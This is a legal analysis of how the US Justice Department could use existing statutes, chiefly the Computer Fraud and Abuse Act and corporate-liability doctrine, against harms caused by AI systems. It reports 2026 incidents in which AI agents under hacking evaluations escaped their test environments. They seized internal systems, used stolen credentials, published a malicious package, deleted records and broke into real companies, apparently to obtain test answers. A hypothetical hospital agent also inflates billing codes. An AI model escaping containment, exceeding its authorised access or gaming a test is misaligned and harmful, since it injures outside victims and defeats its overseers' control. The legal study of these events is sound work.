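# What the US Justice Department can do about catastrophic AI failures under existing law

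## What the Justice Department can charge and what it must prove

The US Department of Justice prosecutes federal crimes and represents the federal government in civil suits. Congress has never passed a statute written for serious harm caused by an AI system, so after such a harm the department would have to use laws aimed at hackers, polluters, fraudsters and weapon makers. That makes it a backstop, an enforcer that acts when no dedicated regulator or statute covers a harm. The department accepts part of this role. On 3 December 2026 it restated its commitment to "investigate and prosecute SI misconduct" (Department of Justice, 2026). SI stands for Super Intelligence, the executive branch's official name for AI since September 2026. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the department declined to be a "general regulator" of AI in a memo issued the same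 day.

A catastrophic AI failure is an event in which an AI system plays a central part in killing many people, disabling critical systems such as power grids or hospitals, or causing a very large economic loss. Such an event can happen in three ways, each of which leads prosecutors to different people.

In one kind of case, an AI agent, meaning a system that plans and carries out many steps on computers with little human direction, does something harmful that nobody told it to do. The intrusions of 2026, in which AI agents broke into other companies' computers, raise this problem. In a second kind, a user misuses a model to prepare an attack. The user is the obvious defendant, and the dispute is over whether the developer, the company that trained the model, can also be charged. In a third, the developer tells customers, investors or officials that a system is safer than the company knows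 it to be. The lie is the crime, whatever the system later does, much as in the Boeing 737 MAX case.

### A statute and a federal interest

Causing a catastrophe is not in itself a federal crime. *Corporate Criminal Liability*, a 2013 overview by the Congressional Research Service, states that in the federal system "there is no crime but by act of Congress". So a prosecutor has to find a statute whose elements match what somebody did.

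Congress can create crimes only under a power that the Constitution grants it, most often the power to regulate interstate commerce. An online AI service constantly sends data across state lines, so the link to interstate commerce is seldom hard to prove in a hacking or fraud case. The general federal manslaughter statute, however, covers only killings in the "special maritime and territorial jurisdiction", which includes US ships, military bases and some other federal land. It would normally not apply if an AI failure killed a hundred patients in an ordinary city hospital.

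Much of the relevant criminal law is state law. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a practitioners' guide to criminal liability for generative AI, draws its main examples of reckless killing from state courts. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fire in a Pinto's fuel tank killed three people, arguing that executives knew of the design flaw and put costs first, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" in the company's conduct and charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a show. California prosecutors won a murder conviction against Marjorie Knoller, whose dog killed a neighbour, but only after about thirty earlier incidents and repeated warnings.

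State law can punish recklessness, though juries and prosecutors have been slow to apply it to technology makers. Federal law dominates the main fields of corporate prosecution, according to *The Development and Evolution of the U.S. Law of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Beale, 2013).

Even when a statute applies, the department may decline to charge. Under its guidelines, prosecutors should weigh the federal interest in the case, the prospect of effective prosecution elsewhere, and alternatives to a criminal charge. A catastrophe would easily establish the federal interest, but prosecutors would still have to prove every element of the offence.

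### The ladder of mental states

The missing element will often be the mental state: what a defendant intended, knew or disregarded. A law-firm article on Mondaq imagines a struggling hospital that hands its billing to an AI agent, with instructions to maximise receipts and obey the law. After some months the agent calculates that the hospital will fail without more income, and it begins to assign false codes that inflate what the government pays. Outwardly this is health care fraud, which carries up to ten years in prison. Whether anyone is guilty depends on the people around the agent. The first four rungs of the ladder can all be shown with this hospital:

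- Intent: the managers want the false bills and set up the agent to produce them.
- Knowledge: nobody planned to cheat, but the billing manager sees the false codes going out and leaves the agent running.
- Recklessness: the manager recognises a substantial and unjustified risk that the agent will inflate codes, and deploys it without checks anyway.
- Negligence: the risk never crosses the manager's mind, although a reasonable manager would have noticed it and audited the bills.
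- No mental state at all: health care fraud has no such version, so take a drug maker whose AI system approves a contaminated batch for sale. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, an executive with the responsibility and authority to prevent this can be guilty of a misdemeanour without having known anything about it. This is a strict liability offence.

The health care fraud statute applies to people who act "knowingly and willfully". Acting knowingly means being aware of the relevant facts, and acting willfully also requires knowing that the conduct is unlawful. The statute therefore doesn't cover a manager who was only reckless or negligent. In the article's scenario, the worst anyone could be accused of is negligence, so no one would be guilty of the fraud under this statute.

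Most ordinary federal crimes likewise require at least knowledge, as Just Security notes, and this is easier to prove on some of the three routes than on others. A user who asks a model for help with an attack already intends the crime, and a developer who lies about safety test results knows what the results were. But the developer of a misused model is hard to convict as an accomplice, because aiding and abetting requires acting with the purpose of making the other person's crime succeed. And when a system acts on its own, the people in charge may have been careless, or even reckless, without knowing the fact that the statute requires them to know.

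Prosecutors must prove the mental state that a hacking or fraud statute requires, even when the damage is enormous. Courts have found strict liability, which removes that requirement, mainly in regulatory laws on dangerous goods, where Congress left out any mention of knowledge and the defendant had reason to expect strict rules.

### Willful blindness

The doctrine of willful blindness lets a jury find that a defendant knew something he deliberately avoided learning. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011; opinion available on FindLaw).

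SEB, a French company, held a US patent on a fryer with a cool outer surface. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought one in Hong Kong, where the product carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him that the design was a copy. He found no patent, and Pentalpha began selling its fryer. When SEB sued, Pentalpha argued that it had not known of the patent.

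A lower court had found it sufficient that Pentalpha "deliberately disregarded a known risk". The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that this standard was too low, but still ruled against Pentalpha under a stricter one. To be willfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha's silence towards its own lawyer was the most telling evidence that it had taken such actions.

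The Court defined the doctrine to require more than recklessness or negligence. A reckless person knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, while a negligent person should have known of it but did not. The case was civil, but the Court took the test from criminal law.

These standards might apply to an AI developer as follows. A safety manager who believes that a model very probably copies customers' passwords, and who cancels the test that would confirm this so that no result exists, is willfully blind. A manager who sees a real risk of this and releases the model anyway is reckless. One who never thought about passwords is at most negligent. The willful blindness doctrine therefore reduces the incentive to avoid testing, which matters because a company's own tests may be the best evidence of what it knew.

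Willful blindness can substitute only for knowledge of a fact, such as that a defect exists or a statement is false. A disaster that might happen next year is a risk, and a developer who ignores a risk is usually closer to being reckless than willfully blind.

### How a company becomes guilty

Because a company has no mind, federal law attributes its employees' knowledge and intent to it. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The railroad's published rate for sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per hundred pounds for most of the period at issue. Its traffic managers secretly agreed to charge 18 cents, and the company refunded the difference. The federal Elkins Act prohibited such rebates. The trial court fined the railroad $108,000, or $18,000 on each of six counts, and fined the assistant traffic manager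 $1,000 on each count.

The railroad objected that fining the company punished innocent shareholders. The Court answered that a company profits from such dealings and can act only through its agents, so the law may attribute their "knowledge and purposes" to the company. It added that a corporation cannot commit some crimes because of their nature, but did not say which.

Under the rule that grew out of this case, a company can be guilty of an offence if an employee or agent commits it within the scope of the job and means at least in part to benefit the company. This applies even if the employee is junior or the company had expressly forbidden the act. The company's guilt does not excuse the employee.

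The rule is harder to apply to large organisations, because knowledge is spread among many employees. Suppose that one engineer at an AI developer knows that a model tends to work around access controls, while a salesperson knows that a hospital network is about to give the model administrator rights. Neither knows enough to be guilty of anything, which raises the question of whether the company does.

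The argument that a company knows the sum of what its employees know rests on the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On 31 occasions a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to file the required reports. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the total of its employees' knowledge, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and others knew the rest, "the bank knows them all". The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough, as well as two head tellers accused of aiding the offence. The appeal court upheld the instruction as "not only proper but necessary" for a company divided into compartments.

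The case appears to show that a company can be guilty when no individual in it is, but *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) doubts that it goes so far. The appeal court also pointed to testimony that one head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and chose not to file on one occasion because McDonough was "a good customer". On the paper's reading, the company's guilt rested mainly on an individual's willfulness, and combining employees' knowledge differs from combining their intent, which courts have generally refused to do.

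Later cases mostly support them. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that, under a civil fraud statute, the government could not prove a company's knowledge by combining pieces of "innocent" knowledge held by officials who may never have been in contact. When the government prosecuted Pacific Gas and Electric over pipeline safety, a judge let the indictment stand even though prosecutors had told the grand jury to consider the actions of all employees together. But the trial jury was told that it could find the company willful only if a particular employee had acted willfully.

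The department is reluctant to use the theory. In December 2025 Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general and now attorney general, and Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Criminal Division, argued that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only where they could also charge an individual. Galeotti specifically opposed liability based on diffuse knowledge. He allowed for exceptions, and a company that deliberately splits up information would probably be one. By contrast, Robert Thomas argues in the *Arizona State Law Journal* that the employee-based rule is too narrow and misses wrongs that are dispersed across an organisation or that arise from algorithms.

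Prosecutors cannot charge the AI system itself. Most federal crimes apply to "whoever" or any "person" who commits them, and Congress has defined those words to include individuals, companies, partnerships and similar bodies, none of which describes software.

There is some case for treating an AI agent as an employee, so that its conduct becomes the company's. In the 1909 railroad case, the Court reasoned that many offences would go unpunished if employees' conduct could not be attributed to the company, and the same is true when a company replaces its traffic managers with AI agents. Just Security says courts will have to face the question, and cites a Canadian tribunal that in 2024 held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot. But that was a civil claim for negligence, and the tribunal did not treat the chatbot as an employee. The railroad case also involved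 real people, whose knowledge and purposes the law could attribute to the company. An AI agent's conduct could be attributed in the same way, but on the ordinary legal understanding the agent has no intent. This is consistent with the department's December memo, under which, as Smalley reported, unplanned AI behaviour does not by itself create criminal liability.

### The powers available, and the size of a fine

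Criminal trials of companies are rare. Most corporate cases end in a guilty plea or a negotiated agreement, and several of the department's powers do not require a conviction.

| Power | What it does | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal charge | Can bring prison for individuals; fines, probation and restitution for companies too | Proof of every element beyond reasonable doubt |
| Negotiated settlement | The company pays, reforms and reports while charges stay suspended (deferred prosecution agreement), or the department files none or drops them (non-prosecution agreement) | A case strong enough to make the company bargain |
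| Civil penalty | Takes money, under some statutes on top of double or triple damages | A civil statute that fits; usually proof that the violation is more likely than not, and often a lower mental state |
| Injunction | Orders someone to do or stop doing something | A court's finding that the law and the facts justify the order |
| Seizure | Takes control of property, such as a web domain | Usually a warrant, based on probable cause |

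The department can combine seizure with criminal charges. In 2018 it seized Backpage.com, a site it called the leading online forum for prostitution advertisements, and indicted seven people who had created or run it.

Fines are the main punishment for a convicted company. The U.S. Code's *Sentence of fine* (2011), section 3571 of Title 18, sets a default maximum of $500,000 for each felony by an organisation, which is negligible for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But if the offence produced a financial gain, or a financial loss to someone other than the defendant, subsection (d) lets the court impose a fine of up to twice the gross gain or twice the gross loss, whichever is greater.

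Suppose a jury convicts a developer of one felony after its agent disabled a payments network. The developer gained $40 million from the offence and other people lost $3 billion. Leaving aside any higher figure in the statute that the developer broke, the maximum is the largest of three amounts:

- the default: $500,000
- twice the gain: 2 × $40 million = $80 million
- twice the loss: 2 × $3 billion = $6 billion

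The ceiling is $6 billion, or 12,000 times the default. A judge may impose less.

To reach that figure, prosecutors must prove the gain or loss behind it. According to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Tax Manual* (2024), the Supreme Court's decision in *Southern Union* (2012) means that a jury must find the gain or loss beyond a reasonable doubt unless the defendant admits it. If the jurors in the example agreed on only $200 million of losses and no higher gain, the maximum fine would drop to $400 million. Without a finding or admission, it would return to $500,000.

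The loss must also result from the offence of conviction. If the only provable crime is a false statement about safety testing, the government has to connect the $3 billion to that statement, which is harder than connecting it to the software. Deaths count only to the extent that they cause financial losses. A court may also set the rule aside if applying it would "unduly complicate or prolong the sentencing process", which could well happen when there are thousands of victims and their losses are in dispute.

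## AI agents that broke into other companies' computers in 2026

Between July and September 2026, four AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. The break-ins happened during tests of how well the models could hack, and nobody had told the models to enter those particular systems. A person who did the same things on purpose would be committing a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030, the main federal anti-hacking statute. Whether the developers or their staff committed a crime depends largely on whether they acted "intentionally".

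### OpenAI's models inside Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, which scores AI agents on finding and exploiting flaws in software. To measure the models' full abilities, it had switched off some of the safeguards used in its released products. On 8 July agents left the test environment and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and went there to get them.

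According to OpenAI's 26 August technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own commands on 41 of the company's dataset-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a late July update that the agents also used four accounts on four other online services.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had run from end to end. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model was responsible, and it had reported the matter to law enforcement. OpenAI noticed odd activity inside its own network on 19 July, eleven days after the agents got out. The next day, nine days after the break-in began, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents'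 files and learned that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

There had been earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, which they were not supposed to be able to access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity that responders traced to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system. The responders took the system offline and blocked the routes they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents escaped the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the leaders of the July response did not know about the message system that the other team had seen in May.

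Accounts of the intrusion give different totals, mostly because they count different things. Hugging Face's first notice reported more than 17,000 recorded events. Its later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 groups. These cover four and a half days, including the preparations, from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. About 12,700 of the actions took place on the last three days, when the agents were attacking Hugging Face itself, according to daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, reports roughly 17,000 actions in "under two days". That is too short, since Hugging Face put the agents' time inside its systems at about two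 and a half days.

The accounts also differ on the number of attackers. Hugging Face described one autonomous agent, while OpenAI described many agents running on two models. Each agent was a separate run of a model on its own test task, but the agents shared tools and stolen credentials, so they looked to Hugging Face like a single attacker.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start checking its own records on 23 July, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment,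 had left the machines connected.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and continued after identifying the company as real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the target as real.

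The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything. In August it found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed for technical reasons, which raised the count from six runs and three models to seven runs and four models. Anthropic also disclosed in its later assessment that Opus 4.7 had deleted records in its target's systems, which matters under the CFAA.

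On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked one organisation, which it did not name. Its testing partner, again Irregular, had mistakenly left internet access open. Two days later, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta for a time-stamped account of when it had detected the intrusion and when it had told the victim.

Google waited the longest to disclose its incidents. Its Gemini models broke into three companies in May, also in a test by Irregular, but Google kept quiet for months (TechSpot, *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*, 2026). It confirmed the incidents in September after a report in the *Wall Street Journal*. Gemini reportedly took no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026), and Google's Heather Adkins said the model had stopped in all three cases (AFP, *Google's Gemini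 AI Carried Out Cyberattacks, Guessed Passwords*, 2026).

### Which word each mental state attaches to

The CFAA offences that might fit these events apply to "protected computers", which include practically any machine connected to the internet. The statute defines "damage" as impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. "Loss" includes a victim's reasonable costs of investigation and repair.

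| Provision of § 1030 | The act, with its mental state | The result, with its mental state | Longest prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | *Intentionally* accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access | Obtaining information; no further mental state | 1 year, or 5 if, for example, the information is worth more than $5,000 |
| (a)(4) | *Knowingly, and with intent to defraud*, doing the same | Furthering the fraud and obtaining something of value | 5 years |
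| (a)(5)(A) | *Knowingly* causing the transmission of a program, information, code or command | *Intentionally* causing damage without authorisation | 10 years if a listed harm follows, and up to life for causing a death |
| (a)(5)(B) | *Intentionally* accessing without authorisation | *Recklessly* causing damage | 5 years if a listed harm follows |
| (a)(5)(C) | *Intentionally* accessing without authorisation | Causing damage and loss; no mental state | 1 year |

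The listed harms include losses of at least $5,000 within a year, physical injury, interference with medical care and damage to ten or more protected computers.

Section 1030(a)(2) looks the easiest to satisfy because it requires no damage. OpenAI's agents copied private data and code from Hugging Face, which would count as obtaining information. But a defendant must have intended the access, and nothing in the companies' accounts suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended it. A charge under (a)(4) would also require a person who intended to defraud someone. The agents were trying to cheat on OpenAI's own test, so OpenAI is the party they might have deceived.

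Subsection (a)(5)(A) does not require proof of access. An engineer who starts an agent knows that it will send commands to other machines, and the package that Mythos 5 published was a program, so a prosecutor could argue that the engineer knowingly caused a transmission. The charge still fails, because the engineer would have to intend the damage.

Under (a)(5)(B) and (C), a prosecutor must prove that damage occurred, but not that anyone intended it. The evidence of damage at Hugging Face is mixed. Copying a file does not normally impair it, and the company found no tampering with its public models or datasets, but the agents altered one private code repository and the company had to rebuild the machines they had compromised. The deletion of records by Opus 4.7 is a clearer example of damage. However, it happened in a test where Anthropic believed the model could not reach the internet,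 so it is a weak case for proving anyone's intent.

### Testing the recklessness theory

Cohen and colleagues see (a)(5)(B) as the way to charge a developer. They write that a prosecutor could argue a company recklessly disregards a known risk if it runs a highly capable model on hacking tasks with safeguards deliberately disabled and some connection to the outside world. They call this a "plausible theory of recklessness".

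There is decent evidence that OpenAI was reckless. Staff had seen agents reach the internet in May and take over an internal system in early July, and the company restarted the tests two days after discovering the takeover. OpenAI would argue that it had closed every route it knew of and that the agents found a new one. A jury might or might not find that reckless.

The provision applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and thereby "recklessly causes damage". Recklessness is therefore enough only for the damage, but the theory applies it to the access.

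The offence in (a)(5)(B) requires a person to enter a computer intentionally and damage it recklessly, so it does not cover a developer whose agents escape from a test, even if the developer knew they might. Suppose an office worker breaks into the payroll server to look up salaries and runs a command that she knows may crash it. If it does, she is guilty, because she meant to enter and was reckless about the damage. Now suppose her colleague starts a scanning program on his own test network, knowing that it may well stray onto the payroll server. If the program gets in and crashes the server, he may have been more irresponsible than she was, since he was reckless about the entry as well as the damage, but he is not guilty of this offence because he did not intend the entry.

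The test instructions do not supply the intention the theory requires. Anthropic's prompts told the model to break in and set no limits on where it could look, but the people who wrote them meant it to attack fictional machines that Irregular had set up for the test. Someone who intends to enter a computer with permission does not intend to enter one without it, even if a setup mistake sends the attack elsewhere.

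The argument would be stronger against a tester who knew the models could reach real systems. In some tests with safeguards off, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on. OpenAI reports incidents that followed, as does Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Even in those tests, knowing that a model could attack outsiders is different from intending it to.

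Attributing the agent's apparent intention to the company would not help either, because the law does not ordinarily treat software as having intentions. The "recklessness" that Anthropic's assessment of the incidents lists among the models' failings is a tendency in their behaviour, and no court would treat it as a defendant's mental state.

Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a federal court in Georgia allowed a CFAA claim over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a customer's car. But Porsche had meant to send the update, so the case supports liability for unintended damage after intentional access, which the CFAA's wording already provides.

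Former federal prosecutors disagree about how promising a case would be. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, quotes Michael Zweiback, who once led the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles. He thinks the department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents", and that if an escaped agent did substantial damage, the department would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thinks it is "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies intended the break-ins, and expects it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to them.

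Raj has the stronger argument on the CFAA's text. Zweiback's point about discretion is sound, but discretion matters only once someone's conduct meets the elements of the offense.

### The Morris worm

Security researcher Bruce Schneier asked on his blog in August why nobody was charging OpenAI, and how its case differed from the Morris worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab". The worm led to *United States v. Morris*, which the federal appeals court in New York decided in 1991. The case is the best precedent prosecutors have, but Schneier's description of the worm is inaccurate in an important respect.

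Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell. In October 1988 he began writing a program that would copy itself from computer to computer across the early internet, which linked universities, government bodies and military sites. He wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. He designed the program to be hard to detect and to use little computing time, so that it would not disturb anyone's work.

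Morris also wanted to avoid piling up copies on one machine, so the program checked for a running copy before installing itself. Administrators could have defeated it by making their machines always report a running copy, so he had the program install itself one time in seven even when a machine reported one. He badly underestimated how often the program would check each machine.

On 2 November 1988 he released the worm from a computer at MIT, to hide that it came from Cornell. It multiplied much faster than he expected, and machines around the country crashed or became unusable. He and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each affected site between $200 and more than $53,000.

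A jury convicted Morris under the 1986 version of the CFAA, which covered anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby prevents their authorised use, causing a loss of $1,000 or more. On appeal, he argued that "intentionally" applied to the whole phrase, so prosecutors had to show he meant to prevent people from using their computers. The appeals court held that it applied only to the access. Morris also argued that he had merely exceeded his authorisation, because he had accounts on several university machines. The court rejected this because his program was built to get into computers where he had no account. It upheld his conviction and his sentence of three years of probation, 400 hours of community service, a $10,050 fine and the costs of his supervision.

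The decision helps prosecutors in two ways. First, the court treated the worm's entries as Morris's own, though he neither chose the individual machines nor directed the program after releasing it. A developer therefore could not escape liability simply because an agent picked its own targets. Second, it did not matter that the harm was an accident. The closest modern provision, (a)(5)(C), also requires no mental state for the damage.

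But Morris wrote the worm to enter strangers' computers and released it for that purpose. OpenAI built an environment meant to keep its agents in, and Anthropic thought that its test machines were offline. Morris's case would have been similar if he had been running the worm on a network he thought was isolated and it had got out through a connection he did not know about. The same opinion suggests that he would not have been convicted in that case. To explain what Congress meant by "intentionally", the court quoted a Senate report on the 1986 law, which distinguished intentional unauthorised access from access that was "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless".

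### Causing an act through another, and avoiding knowledge

A prosecutor might use 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), a general provision on responsibility that applies to anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal offence if that person or another performed it directly. Its usual purpose is to catch people who work through innocent intermediaries. For example, a smuggler who gives a courier a sealed box of cocaine and tells her it holds books is guilty of smuggling, but the courier is not.

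Section 2(b) seems to cover crimes committed through AI agents, because the intermediary need not be guilty of anything and the wording does not require it to be a person. A manager who orders an agent to steal a rival's files would have little basis for arguing that the agent, not the manager, committed the act. But the provision transfers only the act, and the person who causes it must still do so willfully and have the mental state that the offence requires. Section 2(b) therefore adds little against a developer who wanted the agents to stay where they were.

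Willful blindness looks more useful to prosecutors after a series of warnings. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law-firm advisory, says it could matter when a company deploys a capable agent and deliberately avoids asking how the agent gets its results. It also lists evidence that would make an autonomous intrusion easier to prosecute, such as ignored warnings, disabled safety controls and repeated signs of unauthorised behaviour.

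OpenAI's accounts contain some of that evidence, but little sign that anyone deliberately avoided learning the facts. OpenAI's responders investigated both alerts. After the July alert, they shut down a system and reported a flaw to the software's supplier. They may have done too little, but that is a question of negligence or recklessness.

One team at the company had seen the agents' messages in May, but another team handled the July incident without knowing about them. Courts have mostly been unwilling to combine what different employees knew to prove a company's intent.

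In a letter to Anthropic on 2 September, Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked whether staff at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unexpected network traffic before 23 July, and complained that the company had not answered when he first asked. If staff had seen such traffic, that would considerably strengthen a claim of carelessness, but it would not establish an intention to enter other people's computers. Willful blindness can substitute for knowledge, but these CFAA provisions require intent. Congress deliberately changed the word in (a)(2) from "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986.

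### Authorisation, lenity and Amazon v. Perplexity

Access must also be "without authorization" or exceed it. The leading decision on this requirement is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use for police work. Prosecutors charged him with exceeding his authorised access, but the Supreme Court reversed his conviction by six votes to three. It held that a person exceeds authorised access by going into areas of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files or databases. The Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down, so using permitted access for a bad purpose is not enough.

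*Van Buren* would do little to help the AI developers, because the agents in these incidents mostly lacked authorization to access the computers they entered. OpenAI's agents had no right to use other people's credentials or to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. The decision could help a company whose agent may lawfully use an account but does something there that the site's owner dislikes.

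Van Buren also invoked the rule of lenity, which requires a court to read a criminal statute in the defendant's favour if it is still seriously ambiguous after the court has tried every ordinary method of interpretation. The Court found the text clear enough without the rule, and the word "intentionally" in (a)(5)(B) is probably clear enough too. Lenity is more likely to matter for "accesses", because it is unsettled whether a company accesses a computer when its agent strays into it, and a serious doubt would count against the government. Courts have also applied the rule in civil CFAA suits, because the statute's words must have the same meaning in criminal and civil cases.

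*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the first substantial test of the CFAA on a commercial AI agent. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet that can log into a customer's Amazon account with the customer's password and shop for them. Amazon alleges that the visits continued after it put up technical barriers and told Perplexity to stop. According to Alston & Bird, a federal court found Amazon likely to succeed on some of its claims and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until trial. The court held that the access could be unauthorised even though customers had consented, because Amazon had expressly revoked permission. At the end of July 2026, the order was on hold pending Perplexity's appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

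Alston & Bird concludes that courts can apply the CFAA to agents without asking whether a human directed each visit. That seems right, but the Perplexity case is easier than the test escapes in one respect. Perplexity built Comet to shop on sites like Amazon and knew that it was doing so, so the dispute is about permission and hardly about intent. The closest equivalent for a developer would be leaving its agents running after Hugging Face told the developer that they were inside its systems.

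### Suits by the victims

Hugging Face could sue under § 1030(g), which gives a claim to anyone who suffers damage or loss from a CFAA violation. It would have to sue within two years and show one of the more serious harms the statute lists. The easiest to show is $5,000 in losses.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that such suits could rest on recklessness or foreseeability. But although the standard of proof is lower in civil cases, a plaintiff must still prove the same elements, and has no claim under this section without a violation. The subsection also expressly bars suits over the negligent design or manufacture of software, so a victim could not use it to sue OpenAI merely for building its product carelessly.

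An ordinary negligence suit under state law doesn't require proof of intent. Alston & Bird notes that California has made such suits somewhat easier by barring anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil case solely by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He ruled out legal action for now but called for a change in the law, eNCA reported in *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* The FBI had not publicly announced an investigation into any of the incidents by 24 September, Tucker wrote, although a June executive order had directed prosecutors to prioritize AI-assisted hacking.

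### The same intrusion after a warning, in a hospital

All these intrusions did limited harm. Suppose that a developer's agents escape from a test and enter a hospital's network, and the hospital writes to complain. The developer's head of testing replies that a fault in the test environment caused the intrusion and that it could happen again. A month later, with a release date approaching, she restarts the test without fixing the fault. The agents return to the hospital's network and lock its patient records for four days. Ambulances have to go to other hospitals, and two patients die because of the delay.

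Damage is now easy to prove, since the hospital could not use its own records, and interference with medical care is one of the listed harms that make (a)(5)(B) a felony. Her written reply is strong evidence of recklessness, because it shows that she knew of the risk and accepted it for the sake of a release date, which is a poor justification. The warning makes her reckless rather than negligent about the access, but the statute requires intent, and she did not intend the agents to enter the hospital's computers. A charge under (a)(5)(B) would therefore probably fail, despite the two deaths.

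The result could change if a monitoring screen showed her on the first morning that the agents were inside the hospital's network, and she let them carry on to see how far they would get. Because the access would then continue by her choice, a jury could find that she intended it, either directly or through § 2(b), and that she was reckless about the damage that followed. Her lawyers would reply that failing to stop an intrusion is different from committing one, and no court has decided that question for an AI agent. Prosecutors would have a much stronger case if she had sent the agents a new instruction after seeing where they were.

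Even then, she would face at most five years in prison on each count. The CFAA allows a life sentence for causing a death only under (a)(5)(A), which requires prosecutors to prove she intended the damage. Federal prosecutors would normally have to leave the deaths to the state, which could charge her with reckless homicide or manslaughter.

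## A user who commits a mass attack with a model's help

A person who uses a model to plan a mass poisoning intends the crime from the start, whereas nobody intended the break-ins of 2026. Just Security notes that the model's help does not reduce the user's guilt, any more than a human accomplice's would. Prosecutors would find it much harder to convict the developer.

### Charging the attacker

Three weapons statutes in Title 18 cover most of what such an attacker might do. Each also covers attempts, threats and conspiracies, and two have a separate clause on people who help.

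| Statute | What the attacker must do | Maximum penalty | Clause on helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| § 175, biological weapons | Knowingly develop, produce, acquire, keep or transfer a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon | Life in prison | Knowingly assisting "a foreign state or any organization" |
| § 229, chemical weapons | Knowingly develop, produce, acquire, possess or use a chemical weapon | Any term of years; life or death if someone dies | Knowingly assisting "any person", "in any way" |
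| § 2332a, weapons of mass destruction | Use such a weapon without lawful authority, for example against people in the US where the attack affects interstate commerce | Life in prison; death if someone dies | None |

Section 175 of the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2022) makes it a crime to develop a biological agent for use as a weapon, so prosecutors do not have to show that anyone released the agent or fell ill. Section 2332a is broader than its title suggests, because "weapon of mass destruction" includes bombs and grenades as well as chemical, biological and radiological weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003).

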